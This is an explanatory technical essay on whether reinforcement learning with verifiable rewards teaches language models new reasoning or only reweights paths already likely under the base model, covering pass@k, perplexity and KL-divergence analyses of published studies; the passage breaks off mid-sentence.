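# Are the reasoning paths of RL-trained language models already likely under the base model?

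## What "already in the base model" can mean

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a single numerical answer or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several answers to each question, the program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which credits the method to Lambert and colleagues (2024), describes it as the dominant way to train reasoning models after their initial training on large amounts of text.

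The *base model* is the model before RLVR training, and the *RL model* is the model after it. RL models answer many more questions correctly on the first attempt, and researchers disagree about why. Some hold that RLVR teaches new ways of reasoning, others that the solutions were "already in" the base model and merely became more frequent. "Already in" has several meanings, and a solution can fit one without fitting the others.

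### From token probabilities to a response

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of one exact response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A response of 1,000 tokens that each had a 90% chance of being drawn has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, so a model almost never writes the same long response twice. A *reasoning path* is one such complete response, from the question to the final answer. Its *strategy* is the method it uses, and many differently worded paths can share one strategy.

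Two settings change the draw. The model first gives each token a score $u$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{token}) = \frac{\exp(u_{\text{token}}/t)}{\sum_{\text{all tokens}} \exp(u/t)}$$

Here $t$ is the temperature, and values below 1 shift probability toward the most likely tokens. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.6 these become 84%, 15% and 1%. The other setting is top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and sets the rest to zero. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to cut off the long tail of unlikely tokens that makes sampled text incoherent. In the example at temperature 0.6, the first two tokens add up to 99%, so with p at 0.95 the third token, which had a 5%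 chance at temperature 1, can no longer occur.

Temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 are common settings for evaluation. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) both compare base and RL models at these settings. But Yue and colleagues ran their own RL training at temperature 1, so training can sample responses that the evaluation of the base model rules out.

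### How RLVR moves the probabilities

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In that paper, a second neural network scored the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) replaced that network with fixed rules, and one of the resulting models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, became the standard example of RLVR applied directly to a base model.

Its training went through 10,400 steps. At each step the current model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, at temperature 1. A program gave every response a reward for a correct final answer (for code, passing the tests) and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the prescribed markers. GRPO then compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group of 16:

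$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If the reward is for correctness alone, 1 or 0, and 4 of the 16 responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of a response with a positive value more likely in their context and those of a response with a negative value less likely. All the tokens in a response get the same credit, including those in detours and mistakes that didn't affect the answer. To limit each step, the algorithm ignores any gain from pushing a probability beyond a set ratio of its old value and applies a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep R1-Zero close to its starting point for long.

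The model never gets a worked solution to imitate in this procedure. If all 16 responses are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. In a small training run on a model with 8 billion parameters, Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found that reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a correct response to it. However, all questions share the same weights, so an update from one question can change the answers to another.

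### Counting successes with pass@k

A model's responses are sampled at random, so it has a success rate on each problem. The usual measure based on this is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k to evaluate Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, which solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. On one of the problems printed in the paper, a single sample succeeds with probability 0.005, but 100 samples have a 39% chance of including a correct one.

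Drawing exactly k responses and checking for a correct one gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

for each problem, and average over the problems. The ratio is the share of all possible picks of k responses that contain only wrong ones. Say a model writes 10 responses to a problem, 1 of them correct, and the quantity of interest is pass@5. There are 252 ways to pick 5 responses from 10, and 126 of them leave out the correct one, so the estimate is 0.5. If 4 of 10 responses to a second problem are correct, only 6 of the 252 picks miss all four. That gives 0.98, and pass@5 over the two problems is 0.74.

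Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate directly into the formula 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives a biased estimate. For the first problem, where the observed rate is 0.1, the result is 0.41. The formula is correct for the true success rate, but a rate observed in a few samples varies around the true one. Because the formula's curve flattens as the rate rises, this variation makes the estimate too low on average.

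Sampling temperature also matters. For one small Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since a large k favours variety. A comparison at a single temperature may therefore suit some values of k better than others. Yue and colleagues did try other temperatures and found that their base model got worse above 1.0.

### The dispute

DeepSeek presented R1-Zero's reasoning as emerging through RL. During training, its pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its responses grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions its base could already produce. They based this partly on two findings: the base model predicts the RL model's responses well (they have low *perplexity*), and the problems the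 RL model solves are nearly a subset of those the base solves.

Later papers disagree. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) calls it *sharpening* when pass@1 rises but pass@k at large k does not, and *expansion* when both rise. It found sharpening when the model had first trained on worked solutions, and expansion when RL started directly from an unfinished pre-training checkpoint. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the base model failed became solvable during RLVR. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR alters the distribution of final outputs but does not reshape the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), attributes much of the conflict to differences in the base model, the task and the length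 of training. That is probably right, but some of the conflict also comes from different meanings of "already".

### Possible, reachable, typical

In the weakest sense, a reasoning path is already in the base model if it is *possible*, meaning that the model gives it any probability above zero. Softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, every finite response is possible as long as sampling isn't truncated. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, gives some probability to a correct solution to any problem, and to the same solution with every third word misspelled. RLVR cannot take a model outside this set of possible responses (its *support*), but the set already contains every correct solution. With truncation, some paths become impossible. Under top-p 0.95, for example, any path that needs the 5% token from the earlier example has a probability of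 exactly zero.

A more demanding sense is that a correct response is *reachable*, meaning that at least one turns up within a stated number of samples. If each response is correct with probability s, at least one of n responses is correct with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The number of samples has to be stated because researchers choose very different ones. Yang uses 8, Yue and colleagues use between 128 and 1,024, and Wu and colleagues use up to 16,384 on some tasks. Even if no sample is correct, s may be above zero. Wu and colleagues calculate that after zero successes in 8,192 samples, the success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

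When a model is sampled many times, it can get credit for a lucky guess, because checkers in mathematics usually look only at the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would get about 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 tries (k = 1,024). Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the correct responses by hand, and also tested on code, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. They concede that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would produce a correct path.

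In the strongest sense, a reasoning path is already in the base model if it is *typical* of that model, meaning it looks like what the model ordinarily writes when given the question. People tend to picture this when they hear that RL "only" brings out what was there.

An invented problem shows how the three meanings differ. *A knockout tournament starts with 137 players. The loser of each game is out, and in a round with an odd number of players one of them sits out. How many games does it take to find a winner?* One strategy is to add up the games in each round (68, 34, 17, 9, 4, 2, 1 and 1, which makes 136). Another is to use the fact that each game eliminates exactly one player and 136 players must be eliminated. Suppose three weak base models always make a mistake when they add up the rounds, so they reach 136 only with the elimination argument. The models differ in how often they use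 that argument.

| Base model | Responses that use the elimination argument | Chance of at least one in 1,024 samples | Possible | Reachable in 1,024 samples | Typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 in 10 | practically 100% | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 1 in 200 | 99.4% | yes | yes | no |
| C | 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | yes | no | no |

Model B almost certainly solves the problem with 1,024 samples but fails 96% of the time with 8. The success rate per sample and the number of samples also affect training. With 16 samples per visit to the question, B produces a success to learn from on about one visit in 13, and C on about one in 625,000.

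Suppose that RLVR nevertheless turns both B and C into models that use the argument in 3 responses out of 10. For C, the increase would have to come from training on other questions, perhaps easier counting problems where the same idea appeared more often. Researchers who agree on all these numbers could still disagree about whether either model has learned something new, because the answer depends on what "already there" means. If it means possible, neither has. If it means reachable in 1,024 samples, only C has. If it means typical, both have.

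Wu and colleagues work out the ideal case of *reweighting*, in which training only changes the probabilities of responses the base model can already produce. Of all the distributions that reach a given success rate on a question, the one closest to the base model multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. To reach a success rate of 3 in 10, that factor is 60 for B and 3 million for C. The proportions among the correct responses stay the same, and pass@k cannot fall at any k. But Yue and colleagues found RL models whose pass@k is lower than the base model's at large k. Actual RLVR must therefore do something besides this ideal reweighting, including making some correct responses less likely.

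No experiment is needed to show that a path is possible. Pass@k curves and comparisons of solved problems measure reachability for a question, counting any path that leads to the answer. If a base model reached 136 once by adding up the rounds, it would count as solving the tournament problem even if the RL model always used the elimination argument and the base model never did. Perplexity measures typicality, mostly of wording, and ignores whether a response is correct. Comparing the two models' preferred next tokens tests typicality one position at a time, while sorting responses by strategy tests it regardless of wording.

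## The first perplexity test and its repetitions

Yue and colleagues measured how typical the RL model's responses are with *perplexity*, a standard score for how well a model predicts a text. The model need not have written the text itself. It reads a question $x$ and a finished response $Y$ of $T$ tokens, and at each position it gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. The perplexity under model $m$ is

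$$\mathrm{PPL}_m(Y\mid x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_m(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

Perplexity equals one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Four tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 50% and 90% have a product of 0.324, whose fourth root is 0.754, so their perplexity is 1.33. A model that gave every token 100% would score 1, the minimum, and a model that gave every token 50% would score 2.

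### Two competition problems

Yue and colleagues drew two problems at random from the 30 in the 2024 AIME. The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The RL model was a version of it from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that releases open RLVR models. SimpleRL-Zoo had trained it with GRPO on grade-school word problems and easier competition problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Each of the two models wrote 16 responses to each problem, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 wrote 8 responses. Yue and colleagues then measured the perplexity of every response under the base model.

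The base model's perplexities for the RL model's responses match the lower part of the range for its own responses. So the RL model's responses are about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of its own. Yue and colleagues infer that the base model is highly likely to generate such responses itself.

In their abstract, Yue and colleagues go further and write that the RL models' reasoning paths are "already included in the base models' sampling distribution". They take this to suggest that the base model sets the limit on what the RL model can do. In an appendix they extend this to all reasoning paths. On the slides for their talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, they separate the observation that the RL responses are "not surprising to the base model" from the conclusion that the responses already exist in its distribution.

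For 32 responses by one RL model to two problems, the result supports the conclusion that the reasoning paths "exist in" the base model, if that means they are typical of it. The result doesn't show that the responses are reachable by sampling the base model, since even a long response whose tokens are well predicted has a tiny probability as a whole.

The two problems were drawn at random, which is a weakness apart from their small number. A new reasoning path would most likely appear on a problem that the RL model solves and the base model almost never does, and a random draw of two may include no such problem.

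Yue and colleagues also pool correct and wrong responses, and at this level most responses are wrong. Nguyen, La and colleagues report in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a relative of Yue and colleagues' base model with extra mathematical training, got 17% of its AIME 2024 answers right before RLVR and 28% after. The RL responses in the perplexity comparison may therefore be mostly failed attempts. Low perplexity for those attempts under the base model would not be evidence about where the RL model's correct solutions come from.

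Temperature also affects perplexity. Elsewhere in the paper, Yue and colleagues sample from both models at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95, but they don't state whether they did so here, or at what temperature the base model scored the responses. They presumably left top-p out of the scoring, because a single excluded token would make the perplexity infinite. Suppose a model chose at every position among the three candidate tokens from the earlier example, with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. A long text sampled and scored at temperature 1 would have a perplexity of about 2.1. If the text were sampled at 0.6 and still scored at 1, its perplexity would be about 1.7.

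Lowering the sampling temperature thus moves a model's text into the lower part of its own perplexity range without any training. RLVR similarly makes a model more confident. On AMC23, a set of American school competition problems, Yue and colleagues had to raise the RL model's temperature to 0.9 before its *entropy*, the average uncertainty about the next token, matched that of the base model at 0.6. Base responses sampled at a temperature of, say, 0.3 would have been a useful control. If their perplexities had matched those of the RL responses, the test would have detected only increased confidence in what the base model already preferred.

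The base model's perplexity range may also be wide because some of its responses are incoherent. Yue and colleagues prompt it without worked examples, so that both models get the same prompt, and they note that it often writes badly formatted or nonsensical responses in this setting. A few incoherent responses among the 16 would raise the top of the range, and sensible text would then fall in the lower part whatever its source.

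Yue and colleagues don't discuss how the o1 responses scored. If the base model had found o1's text much harder to predict than the RL model's, that would have shown that the test can pick out text from a different source. Similar scores would have meant that a low perplexity says little, since text from another company's stronger model would also pass as typical. The comparison would still have been uneven, because OpenAI hides o1's full reasoning from users. The eight o1 responses were presumably final write-ups, while the Qwen models' responses contained all of their working.

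### Learning from a stronger model's text

Yue and colleagues contrast RLVR with *distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate responses written by a stronger "teacher". They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long responses from its R1 model. They compared it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an instruction-tuned version of that model, and Oat-Zero, an RL model trained from the same base. The distilled model's pass@k is well above the base model's at every k, whereas their RL models beat the base models only at small k.

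Distillation trains the student on text the teacher wrote, raising the probability of every token, including tokens the student would hardly ever have chosen. RLVR trains the model on its own responses, so it can reinforce a correct response only after the model writes one, which base model C in the tournament example would almost never do. A single worked solution from a teacher would show it the elimination argument.

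Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation introduces new reasoning patterns and that current RLVR doesn't. Their pass@k curves support the weaker claim that distillation lets a model solve more problems within k attempts. A student that had only picked up its teacher's habit of writing at length and checking its work could solve more problems with methods it already knew. Yue and colleagues don't report the perplexity of the distilled model's responses under Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which would have connected this experiment to the perplexity test. If those responses don't have unusually high perplexity, either the patterns aren't new or perplexity misses them.

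DeepSeek trained the teacher, R1, largely with RLVR, so some of what was new to the student may have come from RLVR on a much larger model. This brings back the original question of whether R1's own base model could already produce what the student learned.

### Perplexity over the course of training

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the perplexity test on far more problems and at many points during training. They ran 500 steps of GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems, starting from the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models and from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already instruction-tuned. To measure perplexity, they sampled 16 responses per problem on AIME 2024 and 2025, MATH500 (school competition problems) and Minerva (university-level science questions).

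They had each model score the other's responses. When the base model scores responses from the model in training, perplexity keeps falling as training goes on. When the model in training scores the base model's responses, perplexity keeps rising, and it is even higher for the correct ones. The falling perplexity agrees with Yue and colleagues' result. The rising perplexity means that the base model's responses, even the correct ones, become steadily less typical of the RL model. So the RL model seems to be concentrating on part of what the base model writes and dropping the rest.

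Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the model learns from its own samples. A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose a model chooses among three complete responses: a correct one with probability 0.3, another correct one with probability 0.1, and a wrong one with probability 0.6. The average reward is 0.4. Under the simplest form of RL update, the score $u$ that goes into the softmax changes on average in proportion to

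$$\text{probability} \times (\text{reward} - \text{average reward})$$

That gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the common correct response, 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the rare one and 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24 for the wrong one. If the scores change by these amounts, the new probabilities are 0.38, 0.11 and 0.50. The common correct response has become 28% more likely and the rare one 13% more likely, whereas ideal reweighting would have increased both by the same factor. Over many updates the common response pulls further ahead, which would also lower the perplexity of the model's output under the base model.

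The same paper also has evidence of this across problems. The base model already gave correct solutions low perplexity on problems where RLVR raised accuracy, and higher perplexity on problems where RLVR reduced it. Nguyen and colleagues compared the problems whose accuracy had changed most, 64 in each direction on MATH500 and Minerva but only three in each direction on AIME.

This is much better evidence than two problems can give, but Nguyen and colleagues again pool correct and incorrect RL responses when they score them with the base model. A change of format may also explain part of the trend. Qwen2.5-Math models answer some questions by writing Python code and others in ordinary language, and the code responses almost disappear during training. If the base model predicts ordinary language better than code, this switch alone would lower the average perplexity. The switch did not always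 improve accuracy, since the code responses had been more accurate on Minerva.

### Sixteen copies of one proof

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, tried the test on formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so a lucky final answer can't pass. Their base model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, had already been fine-tuned on Lean code. For one of their 200 test problems, they had each trained model write 16 proofs, then computed the proofs' perplexity under both that model and the base model. The proofs were highly probable under the base model for every training method.

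The GRPO model wrote the same proof, token for token, in all 16 samples for this problem, so the comparison includes only one distinct response from it. The 16 identical samples also imply, at 95% confidence, that the model writes exactly this proof at least 83% of the time at the sampling settings used. Kruszewski and colleagues don't indicate how hard the problem was, and a typical proof is what one would expect for an easy theorem.

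They do have an explanation for the collapse. Suppose that 60% of the base model's correct proofs of a theorem follow one version and 40% another. Ideal reweighting would keep that split. But a model that always writes the 60% version earns just as much reward as one that writes both. The usual penalty for drifting from the base model only mildly discourages dropping the other version. It uses the *reverse KL divergence*, which averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over what the trained model writes:

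$$1\times\log\frac{1}{0.6}\approx 0.51$$

A proof the trained model never writes adds nothing to this average. The *forward* version averages over the target distribution, and it would be infinite here because the trained model gives zero probability to 40% of the target. Kruszewski and colleagues' own training method, α-DPG, uses measures between these two. Their GRPO run had no drift penalty, so its objective did not reward keeping a second version of a correct proof.

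### Looking for high perplexity instead

If RLVR confines a model to familiar text, a training method that rewards exploration should produce less familiar text. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, tested this with a modified drift penalty. With the usual penalty, the best possible model is an ideal reweighting with a factor of $\exp(1/\beta)$ for correct responses, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Lee and colleagues insert a further factor $q$:

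$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\; q(x,y)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $r$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. In the Random version, $q$ is mostly noise around 1. In Token, it favours tokens with low probability under the model. In Branch, it favours positions where the model's next-token entropy is high. If the entropy exceeds 1.2, the factor is 1 plus 0.3 times the excess. A position with an entropy of 2.2 gets a factor of 1.3, and a response with ten such positions gets 1.3¹⁰, or about 14.

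For the perplexity analysis, Lee and colleagues chose two AIME geometry problems, reasoning that geometry allows many approaches. One asks for the radius of a triangle's inscribed circle, the other for the area of a heptagon. They sampled 64 responses each from the base model, a plain GRPO model and the three modified versions, and measured the perplexity of every response under the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base. In their main experiments, this model first went through a short round of fine-tuning on worked solutions. The modified versions had heavier high-perplexity tails than plain GRPO, meaning that more of their responses were unlikely under the base model. Lee and colleagues expected new ways of reasoning to appear as high-perplexity outliers, so they interpret this as a sign that their method preserves rare reasoning paths.

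Another part of their paper casts doubt on that reading. Perplexity is the exponential of the average *surprisal*, $-\log p$, and Lee and colleagues observe that surprisal reacts mostly to unusual numbers and phrasing, and much less to a different line of reasoning. Random also has the heavier tail, although its noise is unrelated to the problem. The tails don't consistently track accuracy either. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 was 26.6% for plain GRPO, 26.7% for Random, 25.2% for Token and 28.4% for Branch, and results on single benchmarks varied by several points between runs. The 64 responses also include wrong ones, so garbled text could thicken the tail as easily as a new idea could.

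The experiment suggests that RL-trained models don't always produce reasoning paths with low perplexity under the base model. Perplexity depends partly on the training objective, so a finding about standard GRPO may not apply to methods that encourage exploration.

### When a model scores its own text

Yari and Koto (2026), in *AMIR-GRPO*, return to Yue and colleagues' question for a version of GRPO that also learns from pairs of better and worse responses to the same prompt. They ask whether its gains come from new reasoning paths or from paths that were already plausible under the base model, which in their case had already been instruction-tuned. Answering this requires scoring the responses with the base model, because the AMIR-GRPO model's scores for its own responses measure how confident it is in them.

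Suppose two RL models each answer the tournament question by repeating their own fixed answer word for word. One gives the solution most likely under the base model, and the other gives an argument the base model almost never produces. Each model assigns its own answer a probability near 1, so its perplexity on that answer is also close to 1. Only the base model's scores could distinguish the two.

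RLVR usually lowers a model's entropy on its own text. On AMC23 at temperature 0.6, the SimpleRL model's entropy was 0.22, against about 0.47 for its base model. These values correspond to perplexities of roughly 1.25 and 1.6, with each model scored on its own text. The drop would look the same whether RL had concentrated probability on the base model's existing methods or on new ones.

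## What a perplexity value does and does not show

The probability that a model writes one exact response $Y$ of $T$ tokens follows directly from the response's perplexity:

$$P_m(Y\mid x)=\mathrm{PPL}_m(Y\mid x)^{-T}$$

At a perplexity of 1.1, a response of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 1.1⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10⁴².

A response can have a lower perplexity than another and still be less likely, because at a given perplexity, probability falls exponentially with length. A 100-token answer with a perplexity of 1.5 has a probability of about 2 in 10¹⁸, while a 1,000-token answer with a perplexity of 1.1 has a probability of about 4 in 10⁴². RLVR often lengthens responses, as it did for R1-Zero, so an RL response can have a lower perplexity under the base model than the base model's own responses and still be much less likely.

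A response's tiny probability under the base model isn't evidence that the base model can't reach the solution. Responses sampled from the base model have similarly tiny probabilities, because there are so many possible responses. If 10⁴⁰ different responses each had a probability of 4 in 10⁴², together they would make up 4% of the model's output. The base model's chance of reaching a solution is the combined probability of all the responses that contain it, but a perplexity value covers only one response.

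### One unlikely token in a long response

Suppose the base model gives each of a response's 1,000 tokens a probability of 97%. The perplexity is 1.031. Now replace one of these tokens with a choice that the base model makes once in a million times, such as the word that begins the elimination argument in the tournament problem. The perplexity rises only to 1.045, although the response is now about a million times less likely. The longer the response, the less the average changes:

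| Tokens in the response | Perplexity, all tokens at 97% | Perplexity, one token at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.031 | 1.183 |
| 1,000 | 1.031 | 1.045 |
| 10,000 | 1.031 | 1.032 |

If the base model can reach the elimination argument only through that word, it needs about a million samples to do so. But a perplexity of 1.045 would look ordinary next to the base model's own responses, so this response wouldn't be one of the high-perplexity outliers that Lee and colleagues expected from new ways of reasoning.

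The probability of the whole response doesn't show the fork either. A response with no fork, in which each of the 1,000 tokens has a probability of 95.7%, has the same perplexity and total probability. It is improbable because of its many small wording choices, and the base model could make the same argument in other words. Telling the two cases apart requires the individual token probabilities.

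In practice, the base model usually gives the RL model's choice at a fork a probability higher than one in a million. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that the base model's uncertainty about the next token predicts very well where the two models' probabilities differ most. RLVR thus mostly changes choices about which the base model was already uncertain.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, measured a fork at the very beginning of the response. They split the probability of a response into the probability of its opening $c$ and the probability of the rest given that opening:

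$$P(c,y\mid x)=P(c\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,c)$$

The main base model was Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78% when it continued from a supplied opening (a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay"). The RL model trained from it reached 75%. RLVR raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65. In another base model, Qwen3-14B, it raised the probability of the opening "Alright," from 0.04 to 0.58.

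Olmo's responses with the supplied opening averaged 6,700 tokens, so the difference between probabilities of 0.14 and 0.65 changes the perplexity by only about 0.02%. A perplexity comparison would miss this difference, although the opening accounts for most of the gain in accuracy in these runs. A probability of 0.14 is also easy to reach by sampling, so this fork fits the view that RLVR makes existing behaviour more frequent. The result may depend on the training data. Olmo's data includes many synthetic reasoning texts that begin with "Okay", and Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

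### Repetition and memorised problems

Text can be predictable for reasons unrelated to how the model reasons. Suppose a response contains 200 tokens of reasoning with an average surprisal of 0.5 nats, which is a perplexity of 1.65. The model then repeats itself for another 800 tokens, each with a surprisal of 0.005 nats. The perplexity of the whole response is 1.11. The repetition makes the response look much more typical, even though it lowers the response's total probability, because each added token multiplies that probability by a factor below 1. Copying out the question, using stock phrases and restating the answer also lower the perplexity, as does sampling at a low temperature.

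Memorised problems are a more serious difficulty, because the benchmarks in this debate are public. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, whose problems are newer than the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. The difference is hard to explain unless Qwen's training data included MATH-500.

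Memorization is a concern for the perplexity test that Yue and colleagues ran on two AIME 2024 problems. Qwen2.5-7B, which is from the same family as their base model, was given the first 60% of each problem and reproduced the rest exactly for 4 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and none in AIME 2025. Two problems drawn at random from the 30 would include at least one of those four about a quarter of the time. Testing for exact reproduction may also miss some memorization, because a model may remember a published solution without remembering the question word for word.

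If the base model has memorised a solution and the RL model recites it, the solution will have a low perplexity under the base model, because the base model gives every token a high probability. In that case the path really is "already in" the base model, but this is no reason to expect the same for problems the base model has never seen. Testing perplexity on problems written after the base model was trained would avoid memorised solutions.

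Wu, Zhang and colleagues also compared responses before and after RLVR, using a score for shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. With correct rewards, the overlap was 0.56 on MATH-500 but only 0.23 on randomly generated five-step arithmetic expressions. They attribute the difference to memorisation, but the arithmetic task differs in other ways too. Its answers have long decimals, so rounding one number differently changes much of the text that follows.

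### Scoring the same responses with both models

The base model's perplexity for an RL response reflects how many ways there are to word a solution as well as how far the two models differ. Scoring the response with both models removes much of the part they share. The measure for this is the reverse KL divergence, which the usual drift penalty also uses:

$$D(\text{RL}\,\|\,\text{base})=\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\text{RL}}\left[\log\frac{P_{\text{RL}}(Y\mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(Y\mid x)}\right]$$

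Suppose the RL model's responses have 1,000 tokens, with a perplexity of 1.10 under the base model and 1.08 under the RL model. Both perplexities are low and differ by only 0.02, but the KL divergence is 1,000 × (log 1.10 − log 1.08), or about 18.35 nats.

Getting one such response from the base model takes roughly exp(18.35), or 93 million, samples. The RL model gives each of its typical responses a probability of 1.08⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so there must be about 3 × 10³³ of them. The base model gives each one a probability of 4 in 10⁴². Multiplying the number of responses by this probability gives about 1 in 93 million, the chance that a single base sample is one of the RL model's typical responses.

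*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves a general form of this result for the number of samples from one distribution needed to estimate averages over another. If $L$ is the KL divergence and the log-ratio typically varies by about $s$ around it, a sample somewhat larger than $\exp(L+s)$ is enough, and one somewhat smaller than $\exp(L-s)$ fails for at least some averages. The rule is therefore useful only when $s$ is small compared with $L$.

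*Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves that the KL divergence between two models' complete responses is the sum of the expected divergences at each position. If the RL model always makes a choice at one fork that the base model makes one time in a million, that fork adds 13.8 to the sum, whether the response has 100 tokens or 10,000. Thousands of slight changes in wording also add up. At 0.018 per token, a response of 10,000 tokens reaches a KL divergence of about 180 without any fork.

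Small differences can accumulate even further in agents, which are models that carry out a task over many turns. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) scored the actions of a base model and an RL model on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Under the base model, the RL model's actions averaged a negative log-probability of 12.20, against 10.25 for the base model's own actions. A typical RL action is therefore about seven times less likely under the base model than a typical base-model action, though the two ranges overlap heavily. A sequence of ten typical RL actions would be about 300 million times less likely than ten typical base-model actions.

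Zhu and colleagues then added up the log-ratios over whole successful attempts, including the reasoning before each action. The total was about 228 for the RL model's attempts and 26 for the base model's. They conclude that each step is plausible under the base model but that the base model would almost never produce the whole sequence, which may be why the RL model solves tasks that the base model misses even with many attempts.

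The log-ratio of 26 is suspiciously large, though, because it means the attempts are about 200 billion times likelier under the RL model. Attempts at least R times likelier under the RL model can make up at most 1/R of the base model's output, since otherwise their probabilities under the RL model would add up to more than 1. The base model should therefore almost never produce such attempts. It presumably generated them at a lower temperature than the one used for scoring, which would favour the more confident RL model and probably inflate the 228 as well. The large gap between 228 and 26 is better evidence than either number alone.

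Picking the best of N samples from the base model also limits how far the resulting distribution can be from the base model. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, a bound used in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators. For the best of 16, the bound is about 1.8. Reaching the 18.35 of the earlier example would require picking the best of at least 250 million samples.

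### The total probability of a strategy

None of this means that the base model needs 93 million samples to solve the problem. It may reach the same argument in its own words, and the KL divergence counts differences in wording along with differences in method. To ask whether a strategy was already reachable, one needs the total base probability of all the responses that use it:

$$q=\sum_{Y\text{ uses the strategy}}P_{\text{base}}(Y\mid x)$$

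In the tournament example, the probability q that a sampled response uses the strategy was 1 in 200 for base model B and 1 in 10 million for base model C. Seeing the strategy once takes about 1/q samples, however the responses are worded.

The KL divergence over all responses can be badly wrong about q, in either direction. Take base model C and suppose that RLVR raises its use of the elimination argument to 3 in 10 without changing anything else. The divergence is

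$$0.3\log\frac{0.3}{10^{-7}}+0.7\log\frac{0.7}{1}\approx 4.2$$

and exp(4.2) is only about 68 samples. The average is low because 70% of the RL model's responses still use the old method. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for such cases, in which the KL divergence covers only the responses that belong to the event of interest. Here that means only the responses with the elimination argument. The divergence becomes log 10⁷, or 16.1, and its exponential is the correct 10 million.

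Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, show how this restricted divergence relates to q. Let RL_A and base_A stand for the responses each model writes when it uses strategy A. Then

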